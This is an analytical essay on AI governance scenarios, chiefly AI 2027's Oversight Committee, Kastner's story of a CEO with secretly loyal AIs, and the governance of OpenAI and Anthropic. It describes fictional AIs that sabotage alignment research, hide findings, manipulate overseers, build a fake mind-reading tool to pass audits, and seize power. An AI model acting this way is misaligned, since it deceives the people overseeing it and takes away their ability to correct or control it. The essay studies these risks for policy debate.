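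In August the White House realizes that AI systems are doing most of the AI research. The President, who is used to people flattering him and later betraying him, wonders whether the AIs could be doing the same. OpenBrain assures him that its AIs are fully obedient. The government wiretaps the company's employees, which exposes the last Chinese spy. It also orders OpenBrain to cut more of its internet connections.

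Officials also plan to use the Defense Production Act if America's lead comes under threat. They would take the trailing companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent. DeepCent has 10 percent. Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that this would be extremely difficult, politically and legally, if the other chief executives resisted, but suggest that the government could perhaps win them over by bringing them into the project. The Pentagon draws up a plan to attack Chinese data centers as a last resort. A smaller group considers what to do if an AI escapes human control, and agrees with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system for data centers where anything suspicious happens.

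At the end of August, officials can vet OpenBrain's staff, listen to their calls and guard its servers, but the company's executives still decide what to train and how to use it. The contract does not let a cabinet secretary overrule the chief executive on a decision such as whether to build Agent-4.

### The leaked memo and the three worries behind the committee

Agent-4, which OpenBrain builds in September, is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers tried to give it. It aims to keep doing AI research and gain influence, and it secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain's researchers don't know this, but they notice two odd results, each of which could have an innocent explanation. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment research, as though the model had been spending effort on sabotage. Tools that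 monitor its internal activity also show it thinks about deception and AI takeover more than its work requires.

The safety team asks to suspend Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3 while they investigate. OpenBrain's leaders are interested but hesitate, because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. No official takes part in this decision. It is also unclear how much the executives decide, since Agent-4 runs much of the company's daily operations, including its cybersecurity. AI 2027 compares the humans' position to that of OpenBrain's board of directors. The humans still approve the important decisions, but they depend on the AIs to tell them what is going on.

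In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress subpoenas officials, executives and researchers. Foreign allies discover that they have seen only obsolete models, and European leaders demand a pause. One in five Americans names AI as the country's most important problem. The White House was already nervous because AI had repeatedly surprised it over the past year.

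AI 2027 lists three worries that lead the government to tighten its control. The first is misalignment, since Agent-4 may be working against the people who use it. The second is that the company has become so powerful that it would endanger the country if its aims diverged from the national interest, even if its AI were perfectly obedient. The third is economic harm. AI does a quarter of the remote work that people did in 2024, and unemployment has risen by one percentage point in a year, though it remains within its historic range.

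These worries call for different remedies. Misalignment requires someone who can switch Agent-4 off, and it matters little whether that person works for the company or the state. Job losses are mainly a matter for Congress, which can pay benefits or tax the companies. The government's solution, putting officials among the company's managers, directly addresses only the worry about the company's power.

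The White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to create the Oversight Committee, a joint management committee of company leaders and several government employees. The government doesn't buy any shares or pass a law. It tells the public that OpenBrain had been out of control and that much-needed oversight is now in place.

The White House also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs off after intense employee protests. "AI 2027" doesn't specify how the White House would have removed him. A president can't dismiss the head of a private company, so the White House would presumably have had to pressure OpenBrain's board, perhaps by threatening the company's contracts or access to chips.

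The employees' success is a little surprising. In 2023 OpenAI's staff could bring back Sam Altman because the company was worth little without them. By June 2027 most people at OpenBrain can no longer contribute usefully to its research, and by September even the best can barely follow it, so threatening to resign should give them much less leverage. The protests make more sense as a political threat. A whistleblower has just caused turmoil in Washington with one document, and a White House trying to calm the public would not want hundreds of angry employees talking to reporters.

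Soon after the decision to keep the chief executive, the worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up America's lead. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise, in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while OpenBrain continues at almost full speed. A White House appointee might have presented the options differently. The story splits here into two endings.

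### The slowdown ending: a 6–4 vote to reassess

In the slowdown ending, public pressure and their own fears lead the committee's members to vote 6 to 4 to slow down and reassess. AI 2027 doesn't specify who voted which way, so readers can't tell whether officials overruled the company or some executives voted with them.

The members who want to keep racing still have a lot of influence, and OpenBrain doesn't shut Agent-4 down immediately. It locks the shared memory that half a million copies of the model use to coordinate, so they have to send one another messages in English that weaker AIs can read. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, increasing its expertise fivefold. The researchers ask isolated earlier versions of Agent-4 the same questions, and the copies contradict one another because they can't agree on a story. They discover that Agent-4 hid a great deal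 of what it had learned about how AI minds work so that it could make the next model loyal to itself. This convinces the company's leaders to shut Agent-4 down. Kokotajlo and Lifland write in a note that this evidence would be far more than enough for most people.

Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research, yet a committee of ten outmaneuvers it. The story is consistent if Agent-4 is much worse at office politics than at research, or if the committee decides to lock the memory without Agent-4 finding out in time. If Agent-4 were good at politics too, it would probably have influenced the vote, and events would look more like the race ending.

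During the slowdown, OpenBrain spends October training Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can check but is less capable than Agent-4, the model it had in September. Safer-1 speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and DeepCent is catching up. In November the President carries out the plan from August. He uses the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of the five leading competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20 to 50 percent. American companies together have about 70 percent, but the other 20 percent is too scattered, too hard to secure or too important to other users to transfer to OpenBrain.

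Slowing down therefore concentrates power much more than racing, which involves no seizure of competitors' chips. The committee slows down to keep control of the AI, but then needs those chips to avoid losing to China.

The President bargains with the other chief executives, who want to preserve their power and don't trust OpenBrain on safety. They agree to support a form of soft nationalization in return for concessions, one of which is that the companies' leaders and many of their staff join OpenBrain under a new governance structure. Kokotajlo and Lifland say this cooperation makes the plan politically and legally possible, because the companies accept token payments for their computing power and don't sue.

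This deal gets around the doubts about what the Defense Production Act allows, but only if the chief executives can agree to it on behalf of their companies. They get seats in the project that will build superintelligence, while their shareholders get a token payment for assets worth many billions of dollars. The shareholders would have good reason to sue the executives for agreeing to it. The note in AI 2027 covers the companies' leaders but not the shareholders.

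### Rules for sharing a superintelligence

After the merger, several chief executives and several officials share the leadership and balance one another, with the President above them. They soon realize that whoever controls the AIs could control the country. OpenBrain's model specification, or Spec, sets out what its AIs should do and whose instructions they should follow. It is vague about whose instructions take priority, but it seems to favor the company's leaders.

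Some members are tempted to take sole control, and Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine how each side would justify it. An executive tells himself that he must act before the President orders the AIs to be loyal to him personally. The President tells himself that nobody voted for the chief executive and that an executive order would restore democratic authority. Both are partly right, which makes the situation dangerous. Nobody acts yet, because some members have scruples and others fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. The new models' readable reasoning also makes secret loyalties easier to detect.

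The Oversight Committee then turns the balance into formal rules. It now consists of five to ten technology executives, from OpenBrain and its former competitors, and five to ten government officials, including the President. The full committee must sign off on changes to the Spec. AI 2027 doesn't say whether every member must agree. If so, any executive or official can block a change, and neither the company nor the President can secretly rewrite the AIs' loyalties by lawful means. The Spec also tells the AIs not to help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs. Without that instruction, an executive could leave the Spec unchanged and ask the current model to train a successor that obeys him.

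Another rule lets all members, their staff and their AI assistants read the logs of every conversation with the models. A member who asks a model for help plotting against a colleague must therefore expect the colleague to find out. The rule does little to protect people outside the committee, because Congress, the courts and the press can't read the logs. A plan that all the members liked would stay secret unless one of them leaked it.

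The rules also cover fewer decisions than they appear to. Over the following months, different people decide different questions:

| Decision | Who makes it | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the Spec | The full committee | Both |
| Strategy toward China, February 2028 | The President, after consulting his advisers and the committee | The government |
| Political campaigns' access to AI advice, 2028 | The committee | Both |
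| Treaty with China, July 2028 | The White House, which accepts terms that two AIs negotiated | The government, relying heavily on its AI |
| Most business decisions | The chief executive, who usually asks the AI first | The company |

Safer-3, a later model, sets out three strategies for dealing with China: do nothing, race for an overwhelming advantage, or make a deal. The President chooses to race, which could start a war. His committee was designed for joint control, but on this question he consults it as he would a cabinet. The scenario therefore ends with joint control over the AIs' loyalties and something close to state absorption in foreign policy.

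### The dispute over election advice

The committee's hardest domestic question is the 2028 presidential election. The Vice President is running, and Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world. Committee members support different candidates, and none of them can get campaign advice in secret because the logs are shared.

Some members argue that the sitting government should be able to ask the AI which policies people want, since this helps the public as well as the government's chances of reelection. Others reply that, by the same argument, the other candidates should get this help too. The committee gives both major parties equal access. Some members act out of idealism, but the others know that a colleague might expose them, and they expect Congress, the public and the courts to react badly if the committee decides who wins.

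The compromise holds until the vote, although the committee includes the President and several of his allies but few supporters of his opponent. If the President gets advice on handling a crisis, the opposing candidate gets it too and can try to deny him the credit. AI 2027 calls this help only "mostly-symmetric," and the government's use of AI does favor the Vice President. In May the government releases a smaller version of the latest model to the public, with instructions to improve public feeling about AI. This helps the Vice President, who had been trailing badly in March when the public was angry about AI, even though nobody asked a model for campaign advice. The peace treaty in July also helps him, and he wins easily.

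During the campaign, voters ask him who controls the AIs, and he refers vaguely to a group of national security experts and technocrats. His opponent wants Congress to be in charge, but he replies that Congress would be much too slow. This satisfies most voters, though they don't know exactly who sits on the body that controls the AIs.

AI 2027 doesn't expect this arrangement to last. It predicts that people will eventually realize how much power the committee has and demand it back, and that the committee will then have to either give it up or end democracy to keep it. A divided committee might give it up, because a member who prefers shared power could go to Congress, which would have real influence as long as the AIs weren't all on one side. Ambitious members might instead purge the others. They might also fear that a more open government would uncover their past crimes, and the AI could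 offer them a plan with almost no risk of failure. AI 2027 considers both outcomes plausible and says the struggle would probably be over by the end of 2028, even if outsiders couldn't tell who had won.

### The race ending: a 6–4 vote to continue

In the race ending, the same committee hears the same arguments and votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4. *AI 2027* then describes quick fixes, such as a change to the Spec and a little retraining, which make the warning signs disappear without solving the problem. The worried researchers lose the debate and can only hope they were wrong. Agent-4 becomes more cautious and designs Agent-5, whose purpose is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

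OpenBrain starts to use Agent-5 in November. With access to the company's messages and emails, Agent-5 becomes better at internal politics than any group of people. It makes sure that the committee members see no evidence that would make them stop, and supplies plenty that would make them trust it more. It even builds a fake tool for reading AI minds. The tool gives correct results in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless, and anyone who suspects a trick sounds like a conspiracy theorist.

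The committee is jubilant that Agent-5 offers profitable products, undetectable cyberattacks on China and victory in the arms race. OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more autonomy. China's leader, now frightened of misaligned AI himself, offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause AI development, and most of the American public wants to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that he has no reason to stop when he is winning, and he agrees to continue.

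The committee takes no further part in the story after November, although nobody abolishes it. Cabinet members, generals and the most powerful members of Congress get access to Agent-5 and talk to it for hours a day. By mid-2028 Agent-5 needs permission only for high-level decisions, and the authorities almost always grant it. The government and the company still share formal control of the lab, but neither is in charge. The American and Chinese AIs later agree on a common successor, which kills nearly everyone in 2030.

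The endings differ at first by two votes, since 6 to 4 becomes 4 to 6 if two members change their minds. We therefore can't infer much about whether the leading lab will slow down from a forecast that officials will join its management. What happens after the vote suggests that it is more useful to ask where the committee gets its information. After voting to slow down, the committee hears from outside researchers who have questioned isolated copies of the model, whereas after voting to continue, it relies on reports from the system it is supposed to oversee. That second committee would have been deceived just as badly if every member had been an official.

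### China centralizes first

In *AI 2027*, China's government acts more than a year before Washington, and for a different reason. By mid-2026, chip export controls have left China with about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent is six months behind. China's leader has never trusted software companies, but advisers persuade him that he can't ignore the race, and he begins to nationalize AI research. He first makes companies share information, and within a year the best researchers have joined a collective under DeepCent. The state builds a huge, heavily guarded data center beside the Tianwan nuclear plant and sends more than 80 percent of new chips there. By August 2027, DeepCent uses almost all of China's AI computing power.

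In AI 2027, the Chinese state absorbs DeepCent but keeps the company's name. In the slowdown ending, when DeepCent must choose a way to align its model, the Communist Party orders it to use a quick method, which fails. Centralization helps China use its limited chips and protect its secrets, but it can't make up for the chip shortage. AI 2027 depicts nationalization in both countries as a response to competitive pressure. China takes over its labs because it is behind. Washington leaves the American companies separate while OpenBrain's lead is comfortable and merges them when that lead is shrinking.

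### What the authors claim for the story

AI 2027 says that neither ending is a recommendation and that its goal is predictive accuracy. Its authors think the vote to slow down is better than the vote to race, but they disagree with many of the choices people make in both endings. They say the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about how easy it is to align an AI. They wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them, and then wrote the slowdown ending as the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. If their judgment is sound, a committee like this one would probably vote to continue.

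AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play decision-makers in a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. Its writers say the exercises forced them to be much more concrete and taught them a lot about the strategic choices involved. Exercises like these are good at exposing steps that don't work, such as an order that nobody has the authority to give. They are weaker evidence of what a real president would do, because the players aren't risking a career or a war, and the organizers decide how fast the AI improves.

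The story may also affect the events it tries to predict. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance has read it. The article also reports that the group behind the story now wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, a delay that happens in neither ending.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is a self-assessment by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit where the story's authors work. It finds that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as the story predicted, though most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. The grades don't test the Pentagon contract, the theft, the committee or the seizure of competitors' chips, which all come later in the story. An accurate forecast of AI companies' revenue gives little reason to trust a forecast of what the White House will do.

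The slower pace affects the politics indirectly. In the story, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. When it allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, the AI Futures Project calculates that this would now happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The leak and the committee's vote could then fall during a presidential election or under the next president, who will take office in January 2029 with their own advisers.

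The grading also undermines the assumption that one company is far ahead. *AI 2027* assumed a lead of three to nine months over other American companies, but its authors now estimate zero to two months. The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), drops the assumption and places two competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind OpenBrain at the start of 2027.

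If competitors were that close, the Oversight Committee would have much less power. Its vote to slow down binds only OpenBrain, and during the month OpenBrain spends on a weaker model, NeuroMorph or Elaris Labs could take the lead with a system that no official oversees. The government would need a committee in every leading lab, or would have to merge the labs before slowing any of them down. A merger would also be harder to negotiate, because a chief executive whose lab is only a month behind has more to give up than one whose lab has already lost.

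## Stories in which the company and its chief executive keep control

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's executives have the final say until officials join them on a committee in October 2027. Other stories leave the company in command for good, so they need a reason why no government takes over. Max Tegmark imagines governments that don't know what the company has built. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, imagines governments that depend too heavily on the companies' products to risk losing them. In a story by Alex Kastner, the American government acts, but only after the chief executive has made sure that its action will make no difference.

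### The Omega Team: a company nobody suspects

Tegmark, a professor at MIT, began his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a short story, which the magazine Nautilus reprinted as *The Last Invention of Man*. In the story, a technology company makes its money from narrow AI, meaning programs for particular tasks. Its chief executive also keeps a research group called the Omega Team, which is close to finishing Prometheus, an AI that is exceptionally good at programming other AI systems. The other employees regard the team as likeable dreamers. The chief executive chose its members for idealism and ambition as well as talent, and he warns them that a powerful government would do almost anything, including kidnapping, to stop them or steal the code.

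The team starts Prometheus at nine o'clock on a Friday morning, after telling their families they are on a corporate retreat. By mid-afternoon it has redesigned itself several times, and by nightfall it is doing paid tasks on an online marketplace under thousands of invented names. Its earnings double every eight hours until they reach about $1 million a day, the most the team thinks it can earn without attracting attention. The team no longer needs to ask the company's chief financial officer for cash, so he is the first person to lose his say over the project.

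Prometheus then makes animated films for a new media company, which earns $10 million a day within a month and over $100 million a day after three. Shell companies hide who owns the studios, the data centers and, later, a large share of the world's new technology firms. When commentators suspect that a powerful AI is behind the films, the team spreads disinformation.

Governments' ignorance protects the team at first, and its political influence protects it later. The team's news channels become the most trusted in the world, and after about two years they begin to promote tax cuts, smaller armies and open borders, all of which weaken states. Prometheus selects the candidates who win the elections. The team's firms also fund a charity called the Humanitarian Alliance, which provides better schools and health care than governments do and gradually becomes a world government. Politicians who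 might have objected owe their seats to the team, and many voters feel more loyal to the Alliance than to their own country.

The decision circle consists of the chief executive and the Omega Team throughout, even as its decisions expand from a research budget to the affairs of the planet. Tegmark doesn't specify how many members it has or how they settle disputes, but he describes one disagreement. The team wants to sell computer games until its cybersecurity specialist points out that Prometheus might use them to escape onto the internet. The others then give up the plan, and with it a software market worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The members can evidently restrain one another when their own safety is at stake, but nobody outside the group can. The story ends with the question of what they intend to do with the world.

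### Big AI: governments that can't do without the product

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios written for the Centre for Future Generations. In its Big AI scenario, AI agents can carry out projects lasting several weeks but still need human supervision. A series of deepfake scandals pushes the United States toward restricting models that anyone can download, and investors prefer closed systems. Mergers and the cost of training remove most of the remaining competition. By mid-2027 three American companies have about 85 percent of the world market for advanced AI.

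The scenario has two endings. In one, AI agents do about 40 percent of the country's cognitive work by 2029 and their owners grow very rich without a major confrontation with the state. In the other, Silicon Blackmail, the European Union tries to limit the use of personal data in training, and the companies jointly warn that they may have to reduce their services in Europe or leave. Large European firms say that losing access could eliminate millions of jobs. After months of negotiation, the EU weakens its rules in return for minor concessions.

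The companies then use the same threat at home. Several American states propose audits and bias tests for AI used in hiring and lending, and the companies threaten to stop operating there while offering to expand in friendlier states. No state wants to be the only one to lose its AI services. In Congress, executives testify about responsible innovation while their lobbyists privately tell legislators that strict rules could interrupt services. By 2029 elections continue as before, but legislators avoid passing laws that might lead the companies to retaliate.

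Nobody in this ending tries to take over a lab. The companies keep control of their own systems and gain something close to a veto over legislation by refusing to deploy them. Most writers on AI worry about the opposite dispute, in which a company wants to release a model and an official wants to stop it.

Mergers have left the decisions to the leaders of three companies. Özcan and colleagues don't describe any of these leaders or explain how rivals agree on a threat. They say many executives sincerely believe their technology benefits society, so the blackmail can happen without malice if each company uses its bargaining position when it dislikes a law.

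### The quiet takeover: a government that acts too late

In October 2025, the AI Futures Project published *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025), a story that borrows OpenBrain from *AI 2027* but changes what goes wrong. Researchers in the story know how to give an AI the goals they intend, but nobody can reliably check which goals it has. OpenBrain leads its American rivals by three to six months, and its chief executive wants power.

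In July 2027, OpenBrain's chief executive expects the government to panic when it understands the next generation of AI, and perhaps to nationalize his company. He thinks he is the right person to guide the technology, and he also enjoys being in charge. In August he secretly has the company's AIs made loyal to him, and each generation passes that loyalty on to the next.

An adviser then tells the President that the country wouldn't let companies control nuclear weapons and shouldn't let them control superhuman hackers either. The President issues an executive order creating an Oversight Committee much like the one in *AI 2027*. The chief executive keeps a seat but loses his special access to the systems. Several members consider seizing more power, but the extremely persuasive AI frightens them out of it.

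In early 2028 the committee lobbies for a single national project, and the President uses the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain its rivals' computing power. The rival chief executives distrust OpenBrain's chief executive and insist that their own AIs examine his. The tests find nothing wrong, so officials attribute the remaining suspicion to envy. Later that year an ally of OpenBrain's chief executive wins the presidency and appoints him a special adviser. The chief executive replaces the other advisers with loyalists. Kastner compares him to a shogun, a military ruler who governed Japan while the emperor kept his throne. Chinese diplomats negotiate with him before the two presidents shake hands on the result.

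OpenBrain's chief executive has made the real decisions alone since August 2027, even though officials and then rival executives formally join the group in charge. Full nationalization wouldn't have helped, because the AIs would still have obeyed him rather than the officials who owned the company. Seizing the rivals' chips makes things worse, since it removes the only other AIs that might have exposed him.

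The AI Futures Project's staff guess that there is a 2 to 20 percent chance that a chief executive uses AI to become a dictator, assuming that AI doesn't take over by itself. That range covers every way it could happen. In his introduction to a repost of the story, Kastner calls it one of a few stories that seem about equally likely to him, so this story's probability must be well below the total.

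A commenter on the forum LessWrong doubted the political half of the plot in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that quietly manipulating speeches and social media could multiply the odds of success by ten at most, which would raise a 0.1 percent chance to about 1 percent. The objection applies even more strongly to the Omega Team, which relies on persuasion in every country at once. The objection no longer holds if superhuman persuasion is much more effective than human campaigning, or if the chief executive can fall back on the flaws that his AI has hidden in the Pentagon's weapons.

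The chief executive also can't tell whether the AI is serving him or using him and will turn on him later. Kastner suggests that this risk might deter anyone from trying.

### The people inside the company who might object

A chief executive normally has to deal with directors, investors and staff before any official gets involved. The three stories mostly leave these people out or make them harmless:

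| Possible check | Omega Team | Silicon Blackmail | Quiet takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Absent | Absent | Absent until the President creates a committee |
| Investors | Kept out, because the new firms mostly stay private | Prefer closed models and profit from the companies' position | Absent |
| Senior researchers | All belong to the plot | Change employers for huge salaries, spreading secrets | Not told, and AI does most of their work |
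| Other staff | Believe a cover story | Absent | A few help without knowing the purpose |

A board could have interfered with both secret plots. Tegmark's chief executive uses company employees and equipment to build a private empire, and any director who learned of this would have a duty to stop it. Kastner's chief executive needs help from people on the security and alignment teams, and one of them could have gone to a director. Directors are much less likely to stop the executives in Silicon Blackmail, because those executives are making money for the shareholders and, in at least some cases, breaking no law.

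Kastner acknowledges that the OpenBrain in his story has poor internal security. He recommends that governments demand transparency early and that companies have tamper-proof oversight of every employee, including the chief executive, in place before AIs can conceal their goals. He also thinks that no single person or AI should understand the whole monitoring system. He believes that, with these measures, preventing a takeover by insiders would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment.

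### OpenAI: a board that dismissed its chief executive

OpenAI's founders worried from the beginning that someone could become a dictator. Kastner quotes an email, made public in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, in which co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned a colleague against any structure that would let the colleague become a dictator if he chose to. The company started as a nonprofit partly for this reason, and the nonprofit's board kept control of the business that later developed under it.

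The board used that control on November 17, 2023, when it dismissed Altman. It said publicly that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Investors could not vote to reverse the decision, but Microsoft, the largest of them, offered to hire Altman and any employees who followed him, which made the staff's threat to resign much more credible. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, then signed the employees' letter against it. When Altman returned days later, most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

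The directors had the legal authority to dismiss a chief executive and were willing to use it, which is more than any board does in the three stories. They lost to their own staff, whose freedom to resign protected the chief executive from the board, although people often list that freedom as a check on chief executives.

That protection would weaken once AIs did most of the research, as the leverage of OpenBrain's staff does in *AI 2027*. Kastner's chief executive would be safe from his board only because the AIs support him.

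OpenAI changed its structure again in October 2025. According to its announcement, the business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 percent of the shares and could appoint and remove all of the company's directors. The foundation's safety committee could stop the release of a model.

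On paper the foundation can therefore dismiss Altman more easily than any shareholder could. But when the new structure began, Altman and most of the other directors sat on both boards, so those who could replace the company's directors would mostly have been replacing themselves. The committee's power over releases would also do little to stop a plot like Kastner's, in which the decisive act involves a model that OpenBrain uses only internally. The foundation was still part of the company's structure in June 2026, when Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) judged that Anthropic's public benefit duty mattered more to investors. Axios also expected OpenAI to file for a stock offering, which could further change its voting rights.

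### Anthropic: seven founders and a trust

Anthropic published its own arrangements in a prospectus on October 26, 2026, before first selling shares to the public. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company completed the offering in November at $83 a share and expected to keep about $117 billion from this and a simultaneous private sale. The buyers received very little control.

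Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two special shares that carry most of the power but no right to profits. Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders, holds one, which has 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, holds the other and can elect and remove a majority of the directors. Strategic partners mostly hold nonvoting shares, and ordinary investors have one vote per share.

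Dario Amodei, the chief executive, can't direct the founders' special share by himself, because each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The founders also own ordinary shares that give each of them 1.6 percent of the total vote, according to a second Financial Express article also titled *Anthropic IPO*, so the seven control about 61 percent if they agree. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports, citing CNBC, that issuing new shares won't dilute the special vote.

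According to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* in International Business Times, founder control ends only if fewer than three founders remain in the LLC for 90 days in a row, and then only after a 450-day transition. Four of the seven founders could therefore leave, and the other three would keep the 50.1 percent. If those three decide by simple majority how to use it, two people could settle most shareholder votes at one of the world's leading labs.

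The trust exists partly to prevent a small group from running the company as it pleases. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, so it would have to choose directors willing to do it. Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, chairs the trust. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, also describes the board's two-member safety and risk committee, made up of the chief executive of Novartis and a former official in Trump's White House. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules on independent committees. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister, on the committee that nominates directors.

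The trust's majority has been weaker in practice than on paper. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October, before the offering. The trust was entitled to four of the seven seats but had left one empty, so its three directors were matched by three elected by shareholders, including both Amodeis. The chief executive, whom the trust might need to dismiss, had the deciding vote in a tie, so the empty seat gave him the advantage.

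Anthropic has not published the agreement that governs the trust, so outsiders can't check how shareholders might dissolve or change the trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees have a class of stock that votes only on a few matters. If he is right, the trust can restrain a chief executive who has lost the support of his co-founders or his staff, but probably not one who still has both (Altman had his staff's support in 2023).

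These rules make it hard for investors to push Anthropic into something like Silicon Blackmail, but they also prevent investors from removing a chief executive who misuses the technology. The rules would also make it hard for the US government to gain control by buying shares. Even if it bought every share on the open market, Founder LLC would outvote it on general matters and the trust would still choose most of the directors. The government would have to win over the founders, change the law, or use contracts and orders that don't depend on who owns the shares.

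None of this would expose a concealed plot. The trustees don't manage the company's daily work, and they can respond to a secret only if an employee, an auditor or a monitoring system alerts them to it.

### How plausible it is that the state stays out

The Omega Team story requires governments to stay ignorant the longest. They must overlook the team for about two years while it employs thousands of people through shell companies and becomes one of the largest businesses in the world. Tax inspectors, banks and rival firms would have reasons to find out who owned it. A leading lab in 2026 could hardly hide even its early growth, since training a frontier model takes enormous data centers and outside money. By thezvi's count, Anthropic's commitments for computing power total roughly $800 billion, and investors can read about them in the prospectus.

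Tegmark avoids the problem by making Prometheus so efficient that it starts on hardware in one room and rents the rest of its computing power. His story would be more believable if someone found a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware. On present evidence, governments are very unlikely to miss a leading lab, though they might not know what its newest internal model can do.

Silicon Blackmail is more convincing when the opponent is the European Union or a single American state. Neither can compel an American company to serve it, and both would suffer quickly if the company left. The threat still depends on three rivals acting together. If two of them withdrew from Europe, the third could stay and take their customers, so each has a reason to abandon the others, just as the American states do in the story. A joint threat would also invite an antitrust case, though Özcan and colleagues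 expect antitrust law to be inadequate.

The federal government has better options. It could use priority orders under the Defense Production Act to keep services running for national defense. In this scenario, much of the companies' lead also comes from American control over the supply of chips. Congress might still avoid a fight that could damage the economy before an election, but the President and the Pentagon would be less likely to accept a permanent corporate veto over their policies.

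The Centre for Future Generations' method helps explain why the state is passive in its scenarios. Its team chose nine yes-or-no questions about the future, such as whether AI will speed up AI research at least threefold, and considered the 512 possible combinations of answers. It says it discarded combinations in which the United States and China race for AI supremacy without that threefold speedup, because it doubted that AI would otherwise become a national security priority. In Big AI the speedup is only 50 percent, which rules out such a race and with it the strongest motive for a takeover. The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic in February 2026 suggests, however, that officials will fight a company over a model they simply find useful. The scenarios were not meant as forecasts, and the Centre's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* presents them as a selection made partly to provoke thought.

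Of these stories, Kastner's depends on the smallest government failure at the decisive moment. Officials miss one secret act inside one company in August 2027, and they create a committee before the end of the year, which would be fast by the standards of most legislation. That delay is plausible, but the secret must also survive for years afterwards, through examinations by hostile rivals and the Pentagon. This is harder to believe, even though each test reveals less as the AI becomes more capable than the people and systems testing it.

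Kastner's conditions could also fail before August. The AI Futures Project now thinks the leading labs are much closer together than they are in his story, and Kastner accepts that it would be harder for one group to act against the government if others were close behind. He also thinks a takeover is less likely if alignment proves so difficult that governments have to coordinate a slowdown, because officials would be watching the company's internal work. In his story, inspectors might have caught the chief executive if they had arrived in July, but the committee that arrives later in the year can vote only on the information his AIs select for it.

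## AI 2040: private labs under an agreement between governments

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project on July 9, 2026, is a recommendation written as a scenario. In its main story, called Plan A, the United States and China take authority over AI development in 2029 and hold back superintelligence until 2040, while private companies continue to train and sell models. The six authors say this is not their best guess about the future, but they do intend part of it as a prediction. They recommend that governments adopt Plan A, then try to predict what would happen if they did. The story is therefore evidence of how the authors think companies and rival states would behave if Washington shared control of AI with Beijing, not evidence that Washington will share it.

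AI 2040 aims to avert two dangers. One is that AI escapes human control. The other is that a few people use AI to take power, much as in Kastner's story about the chief executive with secretly loyal AIs. Even if companies learn to align their systems, the AI Futures Project expects that a tiny group, or one person, would command the world's only superintelligences for some months. The AIs would then present them with options that amount to taking over the world. The AI Futures Project guesses that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind understand this and go ahead anyway, perhaps because they consider themselves the lesser evil. Plan A is meant to keep anyone from holding such power, whereas Aschenbrenner would give it to a president.

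### The crisis and the agreement

In the 2028 presidential campaign, both candidates face constant questions about AI and try out increasingly dramatic answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post whose author wrote some of the scenario's text, gives the most detailed retelling of what follows. After several frightening advances, which the post calls "Mythos moments" after an Anthropic model, the government concludes that it can't control events while the race continues. Analysts warn that if America slows down alone, China will overtake it. The President therefore proposes that the two countries regulate AI jointly.

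China accepts because it has similar fears and is losing, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Kokotajlo expects a real crisis of this kind. In the Croatian news report *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, published by tportal, he says that a president will one day panic about AI, and he hopes that ideas like Plan A will already be part of the public debate by then.

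Neither country trusts the other, so the agreement has to work even if both try to cheat. They first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is fairly easy because only a few companies design them and few factories make them. Next they find the existing chips by looking for enormous data centers and tracing customer records. AI 2040 estimates that this would locate 98.5 percent of them. Finally, they move the chips to licensed data centers, where each side's auditors can inspect the other's work. According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop.

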